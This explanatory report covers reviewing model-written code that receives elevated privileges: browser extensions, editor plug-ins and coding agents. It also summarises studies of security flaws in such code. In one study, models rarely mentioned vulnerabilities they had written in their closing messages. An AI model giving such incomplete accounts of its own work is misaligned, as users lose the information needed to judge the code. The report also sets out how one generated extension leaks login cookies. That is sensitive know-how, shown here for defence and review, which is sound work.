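# Reviewing model-written code that receives elevated privileges on user machines

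## How code gains elevated privileges on a personal computer

Model-written code is a program or script that an AI language model produces from a person's request, whether or not anyone has read it. It includes both commercial products and small personal tools, such as a browser extension that rearranges a web page, a plug-in for a code editor, or a script that sorts photographs. Much of it needs elevated privileges, meaning access beyond what an ordinary web page or an isolated app has. Examples include reading every site the user visits, reading the user's files, and acting as administrator. (Windows uses "elevation" only for administrator access.) Reviewing such code means finding out what it does with its access and whether it needs that access.

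### User rights and administrator rights

An operating system decides whether a program may open a file mainly by checking which user account the program runs under, regardless of the program's purpose. According to Microsoft's *How User Account Control works*, when someone signs in, Windows creates an access token that records what the account may do, and each program inherits the token of the program that launched it. An administrator gets two tokens, one with administrative privileges and one without. Windows uses the one without for everything until a program requests the other. The screen then dims and shows an elevation prompt, which an administrator can approve with a click and a standard user can approve by entering an administrator's credentials.

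When a user approves a User Account Control (UAC) prompt, the program gains administrator rights. According to Microsoft's *Understand UAC elevation prompts*, these rights allow it to install drivers, change the firewall, add or remove accounts, write to the folders that hold Windows and its installed programs, and browse other users' directories.

The Windows elevation prompt gives the user little information for judging the code. Windows checks who published the executable file and colours the prompt grey for a verified publisher or yellow for an unsigned or untrusted program. A program just compiled from model-written code normally has no signature, so its prompt is yellow. When a script needs elevation, the executable that requests it is the interpreter, such as PowerShell. Microsoft signs PowerShell, so the prompt names Microsoft as the publisher and shows none of the script's contents.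 If a person opens a terminal as administrator and starts an AI agent in it, every script the agent launches inherits administrator rights without a further prompt.

A program can reach most of the data people would mind losing without administrator rights. Tax returns and photographs sit in the user's own folders, where any program running as that user can normally read them. For a long time the same was true of Chrome's cookies on Windows. Websites use cookies to recognise a logged-in browser, so a thief who copies one can often use the account without the password. Google's *Improving the security of Chrome cookies on Windows* (2024) announced a fix in which a service with system privileges ties the encrypted cookies to Chrome's identity, so that no other app can decrypt them. Malware now has to gain system privileges or inject code into Chrome. But Google concedes that malware running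 with elevated privileges can bypass the protection, so an installer that the user has approved as administrator can still access the cookies.

Apple and Microsoft have been adding checks on individual apps. Since macOS 10.15, an app has needed the user's consent to open files in Documents, Downloads, Desktop, iCloud Drive or network volumes, according to Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS*. Windows is further behind. Microsoft's *Strengthening Windows trust and security through User Transparency and Consent*, published in February 2026, describes a phased plan for Windows to prompt users when an app tries to access files, the camera or the microphone. By the end of October, a beta version had separate camera, microphone and location permissions for each desktop app, but no file permissions, according to *Windows 11 gets a welcome privacy upgrade* (Huculak, 2026).

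### The parts of a browser extension

A Chrome extension, by contrast, starts with little access and must request the rest in its manifest, the file that lists the permissions it wants. The broadest are host permissions, which let an extension read and change pages on named sites or on all sites. According to Google's *Declare permissions*, a host permission combined with the matching permissions for particular browser functions lets an extension send its own requests to a site, read the site's cookies, insert scripts into its pages and monitor its network traffic. An extension with access to a webmail site can therefore fetch the inbox in the background while the user is logged in.

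Suppose someone asks a model for an extension that converts the prices on one shopping site into euros. Its content script runs inside the shop's pages, where it can read and change what they display. Google's *Content scripts* uses the term "isolated world" for the environment that keeps the script's variables separate from the page's own scripts. The content script can call only a few of the browser's extension functions directly. To get exchange rates, it sends a message to the background script (a "service worker" in current Chrome), which runs outside any page and can use every function the manifest allows. The background script fetches the rate and replies, and the content script rewrites the price.

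This split applies least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task needs. *When AI Takes the Wheel* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a study of Chrome extensions written by language models, notes that the split keeps a compromised content script away from the browser's sensitive functions. Content scripts need this separation because they run inside pages that may be hostile. Google's *Message passing* advises developers to assume that an attacker may have crafted any message a content script sends.

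The extension's security then depends heavily on how the background script handles messages. Web pages can also send it messages, either directly if the manifest lists them as permitted senders, or through a content script that forwards them. If the currency extension's background script fetches only exchange rates, a malicious page that can send it messages can obtain only those rates. If the script fetches any address it receives in a message, and the manifest grants access to all sites, the page can make it fetch the user's mail.

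None of this protects the user from the extension itself. The *Extensions Security FAQ* from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, says that isolated worlds are not meant to shield the page from the extension. An extension with access to a site can already read and change everything there.

### Editor plug-ins and shell scripts

Code editors mostly do not give extensions separate, limited permissions. An extension for Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's widely used editor, has the same permissions as the editor itself. According to Microsoft's *Extension runtime security*, it can read and write files, make network requests and start other programs. Since version 1.97, VS Code has asked users whether they trust a third-party publisher the first time they install one of its extensions, but it does not show them a list of permissions. Users who agree also trust the publishers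 of any other extensions that the new one depends on.

*Developers Are Victims Too* (2024) reports suspicious behaviour in 5.6% of the VS Code extensions collected for the study. The researchers ran the extensions in an instrumented copy of the editor, logged their behaviour and scanned them for malicious content and known vulnerabilities. The figure includes anything that could leak sensitive data or endanger the developer's environment, so it is not a count of malware. The researchers blamed an architecture that lets third-party extensions "run unchecked".

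A shell script automatically inherits the rights of the terminal that runs it, which are usually all of the user's rights. A dozen lines that a model writes to tidy a downloads folder could also copy the user's login keys for other machines. Reading the script is the surest way to rule that out.

### Three routes to access

A developer who publishes model-written code in a store submits it for inspection by others. Google puts Chrome extensions through automated and manual review, and the user then approves the permissions at an install prompt. Microsoft scans every new version of an extension in its VS Code marketplace with several antivirus engines and runs it in an isolated virtual machine. These checks do not guarantee that a person reads any given extension closely. The user, who gives the final approval, normally reads none of the code and relies on the listing, the ratings and a few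 lines of warning.

An unpacked extension is loaded from a local folder instead of a store, so it skips the outside inspection. In TechRadar's *Can’t find the Chrome extension you want?*, the journalist David Nield describes installing a custom new-tab page and a tool that charts browsing history, both written for him by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. To install them, the user opens Chrome's extensions page, turns on "Developer mode" and clicks "Load unpacked". Nield's instructions don't include a step for reading the code.

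The user is the only person who approves such an extension, and has little information to judge it by. According to Google's *Declare permissions and warn users*, which documents the older Manifest V2 format, Chrome displays no permission warnings for an unpacked extension. If the history tool had come from a store, Chrome would have displayed the warning "Read and change your browsing history". Chrome also gives unpacked extensions access to file addresses by default, which it does not do for store extensions. Chromium's maintainers write that an extension with this setting can read all files on disk.

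They do not count any of this as a security bug. In their view, persuading someone to load an unpacked extension is much like persuading them to paste code into the browser's developer tools, because in both cases the user runs untrusted code through a tool intended for developers. That reasoning is sensible when the person loading the folder wrote what is in it, but much less so when that person has never written a program and is following a chatbot's installation steps.

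A coding agent, an AI model that writes code and runs commands on the user's machine, removes the loading step as well. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition of an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A coding agent's tools include the file system and the shell. A script that the agent writes and starts runs with the agent's own rights, normally the user's, unless something external limits them. Often no person reads the script. The user approves actions one at a time or a whole class of them in advance.

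GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions* says that before approving a command, the user should verify that it matches the task, that file paths fall within the expected directories (including the real targets of any links), that the arguments contain no unexpected options, and that the task requires any sensitive files and network requests involved. Few people without training could do this for even a single command. If the command only runs a script, checking the command does not show what the script does.

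Pirch and colleagues argue that the software around an agent's model should treat the model as an operating system treats a user, as an untrusted party whose every request it must check. They tested four general-purpose agents that people run on their own machines and extend with add-ons. In all four, the software that enforced limits on file access ran at the same privilege level as the software that processed incoming text, so an attacker who subverts either one could tamper with the other. They left out coding agents, which they regard as more tightly controlled, so the result doesn't carry over directly to those agents.

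### Four failures

Privileged code can go wrong in four ways, and a check that catches one of them may be useless against the rest.

The code may contain unintended flaws. For example, the currency extension fetches any address it receives, which does no harm until an attacker discovers it. Liu and colleagues measured rates of such flaws in model-written extensions at 18% to 50%, depending on the model.

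Over-privilege is access that a program holds but does not need. It increases the damage that a flaw or a takeover can cause, though it does no damage by itself. If an attacker exploits a flaw in the currency extension or takes it over, a manifest that names one shop largely confines the attacker to that shop, while a manifest that names all sites also exposes the user's bank. Over-privilege is separate from flaws in the code, and a program can have either problem without the other.

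Some code is meant to do harm. Underhill (2026), in *Fake AI Chrome Extensions Exposed 260,000 Users, Targeting Gmail*, reports on 30 extensions that posed as AI assistants while a remote server controlled what they did. An extension's permissions are a poor guide to whether it is malicious. Ad blockers and password managers have the same capabilities as malicious extensions, according to Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. A malicious password manager can pass a test of least privilege because it needs exactly the access it abuses. Agent skills, which are downloadable packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do, can also be malicious. Pirch and colleagues note that the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills in February 2026.

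Finally, harmful code may replace code that has already been reviewed. An attacker can buy an extension from its developer, steal a publisher's account or tamper with a library that the program loads. The earlier review does not cover the new code. If an update requests new permissions, Chrome disables the extension until the user agrees, but this does not stop an update that misuses existing permissions. Some programs can also change their behavior without an update. Chromium's maintainers acknowledge that the browser cannot prevent an extension from fetching commands from a server and interpreting them, although the store's policy forbids it.

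People who have a model write a tool for their own use avoid some of these risks, since no unknown publisher can push out an update. This is a large part of the case for building one's own extensions, but the tool can still have flaws or more privileges than it needs.

### Review without an author

The usual defences depend heavily on code having an author. Windows sorts its elevation prompts by publisher. VS Code asks users whether they trust a publisher, and Microsoft's marketplace gives a blue check mark to publishers who have proved that they own a domain name and have stayed in good standing for six months. Even a reviewer who reads the code line by line relies on an author who can explain why an extension needs the cookies permission and who will have to fix it if the explanation doesn't hold. Liu and colleagues write that experienced developers have typically understood the security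 rules of the framework they build on, but suggest that a developer who has a model build the program may check only whether it works.

Programmers were pasting in code they didn't understand long before language models existed, but someone had usually written that code for a reason and could be found. With model-written code, there may be no such person. The user can ask the model what a permission is for, and the answer may well be right, but it is also generated text that someone has to check against the code.

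*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder's founding 1975 paper in the field, defines a "principal" as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and so as the unit of accountability. On a personal computer, the principal is the account holder, so when an agent's script deletes a folder, the system treats the deletion as the user's act. The paper also defines a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before access is permitted, which creates "an opportunity for human judgment about the need for access". Permission prompts are rules of this kind, and to make that judgment the user has to know what the program needs.

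Nield's history tool shows how that knowledge can be lost. The sample request in the article is for a pie chart of the most-visited sites and any further ideas, and it does not mention permissions. The finished dashboard also has a panel showing whether the user tends to reach sites by bookmark, typed address or link. Nield added it because Claude pointed out that Chrome made this data available, which Nield hadn't known. A reviewer checking whether the tool needs all its access could ask Nield what the tool was supposed to do, but would have to work out from the code why it does it that way.

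## Security flaws in the privileged code that models write

The most direct evidence on flaws in model-written extensions comes from ChromeSecBench, the test set that Liu and colleagues built for their Chrome study. They took 140 small extensions from lists of vulnerable extensions published by three earlier research projects, and wrote a short description of what each one did, much as a customer might describe it. They gave each description to each of nine models up to 12 times, for at most 1,680 attempts per model. Each prompt also included a cut-down version of the original manifest and a general instruction to "Ensure the extension works correctly and securely".

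The models' extensions averaged about 200 lines. The researchers ran them through CoCo, a static analysis tool, which examines code without running it. CoCo traces how data moves through a program and reports a flaw when, for example, a message from outside the extension can trigger a file download or reach the browser's cookies. The researchers checked 200 of CoCo's verdicts by hand and found few errors.

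### How an extension leaks a login cookie

One of the prompts asked for an extension that manages a user's login cookies for the US Patent and Trademark Office and opens the office's site in its own window. In one attempt, GPT-4o wrote a background script that tells other programs whether the user is logged in. It leaks the login as follows:

1. The background script registers a listener for messages from outside the extension.
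2. Another extension sends it a message asking for a login check.
3. The listener confirms that the message asks for a login check. Chrome also supplies the sender's identity, but the code never looks at it.
4. The script requests the office's login cookie from Chrome, which supplies it because the manifest grants the extension that access.
5. The script replies that the user is logged in, and attaches the cookie.

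The cookie may let the sender use the account. A yes or no would have answered the question, so even an honest sender didn't need the cookie. The user wouldn't notice anything, because the window opens and the login works.

By default, any other extension on the machine can send messages to an "onMessageExternal" listener, as can any web page that the manifest permits. The danger therefore depends on what else the user has installed and on the manifest, which few users will ever open. The fix is a small change from "onMessageExternal" to "onMessage", which accepts messages only from the extension's own parts. The generated code used "onMessage" when the researchers spelled out security requirements, such as checking where inputs come from.

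Liu and colleagues sorted the flaws into four types. Each count below is the sum of their figures for all nine models, and one extension can count more than once.

| Flaw | What an outsider can make the extension do | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged storage access | Reveal or alter cookies, history, bookmarks or saved data | 1,749 |
| Cross-origin requests | Fetch any web address, bypassing the browser's separation of sites | 267 |
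| Arbitrary file downloads | Save a file from any address to the user's machine | 187 |
| Code execution | Run the outsider's code inside a web page | 54 |

The currency extension that fetches any address it receives has the cross-origin flaw. GPT-4o produced the same flaw when asked for a tool to download crossword puzzles. Code execution was rare but is the most dangerous of the four flaws. Gemini 2.0 Pro produced 21 of the 54 cases.

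The worst categories were authentication and cookie management. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced at least one flawed extension for five of the six authentication prompts (83%) and seven of the nine cookie prompts (78%). The category for bookmarks, history and tabs is larger, with 34 prompts, and DeepSeek-R1 produced at least one flawed extension for 74% of them. Nield's browsing-history tool would belong in this category.

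### How many of the extensions were flawed

The paper's headline range of 18% to 50% is the share of the 140 prompts for which at least one of a model's attempts had a flaw. A prompt that led to a flawed extension in one of 12 attempts counts the same as one that did so every time, so the range should not be read as the share of extensions that had a flaw.

Someone who asks for an extension once and installs the result needs the rate per extension, which can be calculated from other figures in the paper. CoCo could analyse 98.8% of GPT-4o's 1,680 attempts, or about 1,660, and 115 of those extensions were flawed, a rate of 6.9%. The same calculation gives 11.2% for the nine models together.

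| Model | Prompts with at least one flawed attempt | Flawed extensions | Share of analysed extensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 18.6% | 108 | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o | 29.3% | 115 | 6.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 30.7% | 118 | 7.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 50.0% | 185 | 11.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.0% | 195 | 11.7% |
| o3-mini | 28.6% | 193 | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.0% | 199 | 12.1% |
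| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 44.3% | 251 | 15.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.3% | 277 | 17.4% |

The paper's prompt rates for Llama and DeepSeek-V3 seem to be swapped, since its category figures add up to about 39% for Llama and 50% for DeepSeek-V3. A separate experiment supports the lower figures. Liu and colleagues reran GPT-4o on all the prompts at five temperature settings, which control how random a model's output is. Between 5.5% and 7.1% of the extensions had flaws, with no significant difference between settings.

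The flaws were also concentrated in certain requests. GPT-4o produced at least one flawed attempt on 29% of the prompts, compared with about 58% if its flawed attempts had been spread evenly. On the other 99 prompts, the analysis found no flaws in any attempt. A single average therefore overstates the risk for many requests and understates it for a tool that handles logins.

Liu and colleagues also concluded that reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, tended to do worse. The rates per extension only weakly support this. Of the three reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 had the highest rate of all nine models tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking had the lowest, and o3-mini was close to the average. Their combined rate was 12.1%, compared with 10.8% for the other six. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini both did worse than the non-reasoning model from the same company, but Gemini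 2.0 Flash Thinking did much better than Gemini 2.0 Pro.

Part of the case against o3-mini is its "density" of 4.83 vulnerabilities per scenario, the highest in the study. This figure is its 193 flawed extensions divided by the 40 prompts on which it failed at least once, not the number of flaws in each extension. The model failed on relatively few prompts, but on those it failed in about five of 12 attempts on average.

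The rate per extension is probably higher than it would be for an ordinary mix of requests, because all the prompts describe extensions that had already turned out to be vulnerable and so lean towards features that are easy to get wrong. But CoCo detects only a fixed list of dangerous data flows and would miss other kinds of mistake. The researchers did not check whether the extensions worked or whether an attacker could exploit them. They also supplied the manifests, so the results don't show how well models choose permissions. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, which is old for this field.

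### How human developers do

Whether 11% is bad depends partly on how secure the code would have been if people had written it. The original extensions can't be used for that comparison, because the researchers picked them for being vulnerable.

*I have no idea how to make it safer*, by Agarwal, Mrowczynski and colleagues, provides the nearest thing to a human baseline. In the second half of 2024 they interviewed 21 people who help make extensions for the Chrome and Mozilla stores, and 17 of them worked on two coding tasks while sharing their screens. The researchers did not reveal beforehand that they were interested in security.

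The first task was to let shoppers save their address on a mock shopping site. Fourteen of the 17 chose the browser's storage for extensions, which web pages can't read. Two chose ordinary web storage, which the shop's own scripts can read. The 14 often made the safe choice for reasons other than security, such as syncing between devices, and several named ordinary web storage as a good alternative.

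The second task was to show Amazon's price for a product in a frame on the same shopping site. Amazon sends an instruction that forbids other sites from framing its pages, which protects users against being tricked into clicking on something hidden. Twelve developers got the frame to work, nine of them by removing Amazon's instruction. The other three replaced it with a setting meant to allow only the one shop, but most modern browsers ignore that setting, so they disabled the protection without realizing it. Still, ten participants said tampering with such instructions was dangerous, and eight were open to alternatives such as opening Amazon in a new tab.

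Neither task involved messages to a background script, so the study has no figure comparable to the 11%. In interviews, six participants said they had never considered attacks on extensions by malicious websites, and five dismissed them as unrealistic. Only three seemed to understand thoroughly why browsers isolate the parts of an extension from each other. The developers also missed excess permissions that the researchers had planted in the manifests, and eight of the 17 noticed nothing wrong in them.

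The human baseline in Agarwal and colleagues' study was also not purely human. Seven participants consulted ChatGPT on the second task, and one solved the first by pasting the whole task description into ChatGPT and copying the answer. Six of the twelve who finished the second task took their entire solution from a popular post on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. These conditions are closer to how people write extensions in practice than a closed-book test would be, but they make it harder to compare people with models.

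### How current models do

Nobody appears to have repeated the extension test on current models. The recent evidence comes from other kinds of software, mostly web applications and established open-source projects.

Wu, Ge and colleagues tested six coding agents in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (October 2026). They removed the code around each of 150 real vulnerabilities and asked the agents to write the missing part from a description that never mentioned security. Each vulnerability became three tasks: writing a function, whole files, and a larger part of the source tree. Hidden tests then checked whether the program worked, and also attacked it.

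Depending on the agent, 74% to 91% of the programs worked, but only 16% to 25% both worked and withstood the attack. Claude Fable 5 had the best result, at 25.1%.

An agent can test its work carefully and still leave a security flaw in it. In one task, Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a service that imports archives uploaded by users. It wrote 33 checks of its own, found and fixed a problem with corrupt archives, and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But it read the archives with a standard parser in its default mode, which lets an uploaded file create program objects of the uploader's choosing, and the service failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the parser's safe mode and passed.

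The results by type of weakness matter most for extensions. The agents did best on memory safety, where about a third of attempts worked and were secure. Memory safety usually requires a local check that careful programmers include anyway, such as confirming that a value fits the space reserved for it. The agents did worst where security depends on an unstated rule. On tasks about information exposure, where a program reveals data it should withhold, one of 144 attempts succeeded. On server-side request forgery, where an outsider gets a server to fetch an address of the outsider's choosing, three of 126 succeeded.

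These are similar to the cookie leak and the currency extension's flaw. In both, the code is unsafe only because of who may call it, and a request for a price converter does not include that information. The comparison is based on 15 vulnerabilities in other kinds of software, so it gives reason to expect problems in new extensions but does not measure how common they are.

Like the 11%, the 25% is not a general rate, because Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured hard cases, with long repairs in large projects. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports very different results on easier tasks. It covers three runs of 28 tasks, each asking for the server side of a web application. Without any security guidance, 51 of the 73 working programs also withstood the attacks.

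Results from real use look worse. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) covers applications that people built by describing them to an AI agent, and finds at least one vulnerability in 91.0% of those publicly deployed. One vulnerability is again enough for an application to count as a failure, and a large application has many places to go wrong. More worryingly, about two thirds of the vulnerabilities were rated high or critical in severity.

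### Flaws that models copy

People often ask a model to change an existing program or use it as a pattern, and the model can copy that program's flaws into new code. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested this with 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects. The tasks in each pair required the same missing code and differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the target vulnerability in 91% of attempts when the similar code was secure and in 42% when it was insecure. Across five models, the average drop was 35 percentage points.

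The effect was much smaller when the neighbouring code consisted of separate web applications that the agent didn't need to consult. Compared with having no neighbouring code, insecure applications lowered the share of working, secure programs by 3.4 points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4 points. Agents seem to copy most from code they have to read for the job.

Liu and colleagues had seen something similar with extensions. When their prompts described how the original extension implemented its features, or which browser functions it used, the rate of flawed results rose for most models, in some cases to 60% or more. The same copying may explain the increase, since the originals were vulnerable, but the researchers did not isolate the cause. The finding is awkward to turn into advice for users, because a more detailed request would normally seem more careful.

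Sun and colleagues asked three of the models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, to review vulnerable code they had just written, and the models identified the specific bug in about 70% of cases. Without being asked, they almost never raised it. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the possible vulnerability in its closing message in 11.8% of cases, Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, and the other three models in none, so a user who reads only that message will usually get no hint of the problem. By contrast, most of the human developers who tampered with Amazon's instruction voiced some unease, although an interviewer had asked them to think aloud.

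### Whether it helps to ask for secure code

Asking for security helps. Wu and colleagues reran four of their agents with one extra sentence telling them to make the program secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. The share of programs that worked and withstood attack rose from about 25% to 46% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and by 16 to 17 points for Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only about one point. The added instruction barely changed how many programs worked.

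But it hardly helped with information exposure or request forgery, which stayed near the bottom. ChromeSecBench's prompts already contained a general instruction of this kind, and the models' code still leaked cookies. A specific requirement to check where inputs come from did change the patent-office extension. But to write that requirement, a user must already know that strangers can send messages to an extension, and more than half of the professional developers had never considered this or did not believe it.

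A reminder does not fully offset bad examples either. In the C and C++ tasks, a general security hint brought GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% when the nearby code was secure, but only to 68% when it was insecure. A more specific warning not to copy bugs from existing code also narrowed the gap but did not close it. In the web application tasks, that warning reduced the benefit of good examples too, so the agents seem to have relied less on existing code, whether good or bad.

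In the three runs of 28 tasks, the share of working programs that withstood attack rose from 65–75% without guidance to 83–91% with it. In one of those runs, though, the number of programs that were both working and secure fell from 18 without guidance to 16 and 15 under the two kinds of guidance tested. The percentage rose because fewer programs worked. The other two runs showed real gains under at least one kind of guidance, but with only 28 tasks in each, a different outcome on a few programs would change the results substantially.

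A longer instruction can also change what the model builds. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each build 100 web applications twice, once with a paragraph of standard security requirements in the prompt, such as hashing passwords and securing session cookies, and once without it. With the paragraph, automated scanners reported 35% fewer problems, down from about 20 per application to between 13 and 14. Serious findings in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54. Most of the improvement was in routine settings, such as security headers, and nobody confirmed that the reported problems were exploitable.

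Adding the same paragraph to the prompt roughly doubled the number of outside packages that the applications declared, from about three each to more than six. The agents often treated the requirements as features to build. Among comparable applications whose descriptions involved no users or accounts, 95% declared a login or session package when the prompt contained the paragraph, compared with 45% when it did not. Serious warnings about known vulnerabilities in packages rose from 198 to 344.

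Andročec traced the new warnings that appeared with the paragraph to three packages, all of which had alternatives that did the same job. The twelve applications that used only such alternatives had no serious package warnings, while all 67 that used at least one of the three packages did. The comparison was made after the fact, and Claude Code wrote nearly all of the twelve, but it suggests naming the packages to use in the prompt as well as the protections. A user who asks only for "secure" code leaves the choice of packages to the agent, and may get a program with fewer mistakes in its own code but twice as many outside packages to check.

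## Choosing and limiting the permissions the code asks for

How much an attacker gains from a flaw depends largely on the permissions in the manifest. Suppose someone asks a model for an extension that summarises the current page when they press a button. The extension has to read the page's text, send it to a summarising service and display the reply. The model could write either of these manifests, and the button would work the same way with both:

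```
Access on a click
  "permissions": ["activeTab", "scripting"]

Access to all sites
  "permissions": ["scripting"],
  "host_permissions": ["<all_urls>"]
```

The "scripting" permission lets an extension insert a script into any page it can access. The other entries determine which pages the extension can access and when.

### One tab or every site

With "activeTab", the extension cannot read any page until the user invokes it, for example by clicking its button or pressing its keyboard shortcut. Chrome then gives it access to the current tab. According to Google, this access lasts until the user leaves the site or closes the tab. With "<all_urls>", the extension can read and change almost every page from the moment the user installs it.

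If an attacker takes over the all-sites version of the extension, their code can run in every page the user opens, record what the user types on their bank's site and alter what the user sees. It can also fetch pages from sites where the user is logged in, even if those sites aren't open. In the activeTab version, the code has to wait for the user to click, and can then access only one site in one tab.

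That can still be a serious loss. A script inside a webmail page can request other pages from the same site, so a single click on an email could expose the whole mailbox. But someone who only summarises news articles would lose very little.

When a user installs the extension from the store, the browser shows a warning for the all-sites version but not for the "activeTab" version. It shows no warnings for an unpacked extension, so the owner has to open the manifest to find out which version the model wrote.

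Some features need permanent access. An ad blocker can't wait for a click, and neither can an extension that summarises every article as it loads. EFF's *Google's Plans for Chrome Extensions Won't Really Help Security* (2019) argued that Manifest V3, the current manifest format, which was then a proposal, would let users restrict an extension to particular sites, but that extensions designed to run everywhere could still leak data.

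An extension's manifest can list permissions as optional for features that only some users want, and the extension then requests them when it needs them. In a discussion under Indie Hackers' *Google removed our 4m user Chrome extension*, the developer of the screenshot tool GoFullPage says it requires only "activeTab" and two storage permissions. It asks for more when, for example, a user captures a page with embedded frames. The summariser could do the same for pages that keep their text in a frame from another site.

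Users can also limit the access that a broad manifest requests. *Extension Permissions*, a document on Chromium's internals, describes a feature that withholds the site access an extension requests until the user grants it. A user who knows about this feature can make the all-sites summariser behave much like the activeTab one.

### When an update asks for more

Permission creep occurs when a program gains permissions over time or does more with the access it already has. The first form is more visible and begins with an update. If the summariser started with "activeTab" and version 2 requests access to all sites so that it can add automatic summaries, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts the new permission.

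Many new permissions don't trigger this prompt, because Chrome compares the permissions' warnings rather than the permissions themselves. Chromium lists two exceptions: some permissions, such as storage, have no warning, and others fall under a warning the user has already accepted. For example, an extension with access to the browsing history can add access to the most-visited sites without a prompt. In the developers' forum thread *Extension new permissions* (Lobanov, 2025), Oliver Dunk wrote that Chrome shows no prompt if the user has already consented to something broader.

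Chrome also keeps a record of the permissions users have granted. If an extension has a permission in version 1 and drops it in version 2, people who installed version 1 see no prompt when version 3 restores it. Removing a permission therefore limits what the current version can do, but a later version can restore it without asking those users again.

The prompt can drive users away. In *I lost 50,000 Chrome extension users after adding required permissions*, Maddock describes an update meant to stop Chrome from blocking a pop-up window on the extension's companion website. The only suitable permission also covered cookies, location, the microphone and the camera, and the prompt listed them all. The extension lost 50,000 users over a few days, compared with about 700 uninstalls on a normal day. Maddock made the permission optional, but the extension kept losing users during the 12 hours Google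 took to approve the change.

Maddock thinks that most of these people had stopped using the extension and only noticed it because of the prompt, so the damage may be smaller than it looks. *Questions about disabled users and Chrome Store stats* (GrungeL, 2023) describes a similar case, in which GrungeL accidentally changed one subdomain in a manifest and triggered the prompt. The store's statistics showed a spike in uninstalls, but GrungeL's own tracking page recorded no more than usual.

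Even so, a developer who expects to lose users at each prompt has a reason to request broad access in the first version, when users have to approve something anyway. The summariser's developer could request access to all sites on day one and add automatic summaries a year later without a prompt. Palant (2017), in *Revisiting permission prompt for Firefox extensions*, similarly considered restoring a search-page extension's access to all secure sites while most Firefox users would still not see a prompt for it, because later updates might need it. The motive was harmless, but the extension would have had access to every secure site for the sake of search engines it might never support.

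Google discourages this. In 2019 it told developers to switch to narrower permissions where possible before a store policy change that October (Chromium Blog, 2019). Optional permissions also weaken the incentive, because adding one in an update never disables the extension. Google's *Permission warnings* recommends them for features that need a permission that triggers a warning.

None of this applies to a personal tool that its owner loads unpacked, because the owner has no users to lose and gets no permission prompt. If they ask the model for automatic summaries and the model adds "<all_urls>" to the manifest, the only sign is a changed line in a file they may never have opened.

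### When the same permissions do more

The other form of permission creep doesn't change the manifest. Suppose version 2 of the all-sites summariser records the address of every page the user visits and sends the list to its developer. The update needs no new permission, so Chrome installs it without a prompt.

*Are chrome extensions compliant with the spirit of least privilege?* (Picazo-Sanchez, Ortiz-Martin and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem with permissions an extension has never used. An extension can request access to cookies, leave it unused for a year, and then start reading cookies in an update the user doesn't notice. An unused permission is therefore worth removing even when the current code is harmless.

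An extension's behaviour can also change without an update. Manifest V3 bans code that an extension downloads after installation, a rule that EFF welcomed, but the ban doesn't cover what happens on a server. Both versions of the summariser send page text to an outside service, whose operator could start keeping or selling the text without changing the extension. The activeTab version doesn't prevent this, but it limits the risk to pages the user chose to summarise.

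### How many extensions hold access they don't use

Picazo-Sanchez and colleagues downloaded 136,018 browser extensions from Chrome's store in December 2019 and compared each manifest with the code. They counted an extension as over-privileged if it requested at least one permission whose functions did not appear in its code. The share that complied with least privilege was 39.8% according to the paper's abstract, but 40.8% (55,548 extensions) according to its detailed results.

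Many of the unused permissions were sensitive. Of the 18,991 extensions that requested access to cookies, 12,174 never used it. Of the 15,602 that requested "webRequest", which lets an extension observe network traffic, 10,667 never used it.

The most common unused permission was "tabs", and the researchers suspect that its name confuses developers. An extension needs it only to see the address, title and icon of open tabs. More than 80 functions and events for handling tabs work without it. The summariser doesn't need it, since "activeTab" already gives it the address and title of the current tab.

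The test misses some of the worst over-privilege because it automatically passes any extension that requests only site addresses, however many sites they cover. In the manifest format of the time, a summariser that requested access to all sites could have passed, even though it needed access to only one tab.

The analysis probably also fails some extensions that should pass. The second most common "unused" permission, with 25,053 extensions, was "activeTab". It has no functions of its own for a scanner to find, because it temporarily unlocks functions that belong to other permissions. The analysis also can't follow heavily disguised code or code that an extension generates while running, and up to 24% of the extensions may generate code this way. The researchers therefore call the extensions that failed "potentially" over-privileged.

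Six months later, they repeated the analysis and found little change. The number of extensions with an unused "cookies" permission fell from 12,174 to 11,352, and the number with an unused "tabs" permission stayed almost the same. An earlier study by Felt and colleagues found that 14.7% of 1,000 extensions were over-privileged, compared with about 60% here, but the samples and methods differ too much to show a trend. The figures also describe extensions from before Manifest V3. As late as March 2021, Picazo-Sanchez and colleagues found no extension in the store that used it.

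### How models choose between narrow and broad access

The closest measurement of how models choose permissions comes from AI agents selecting tools. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks, such as enrolling a student in a course or correcting the time stamp on an article. Each task came with six tools, three with low privileges and three with high ones. Two AI judges and then human reviewers had checked that any of the six could complete the task alone, so a model never needed a high-privilege tool.

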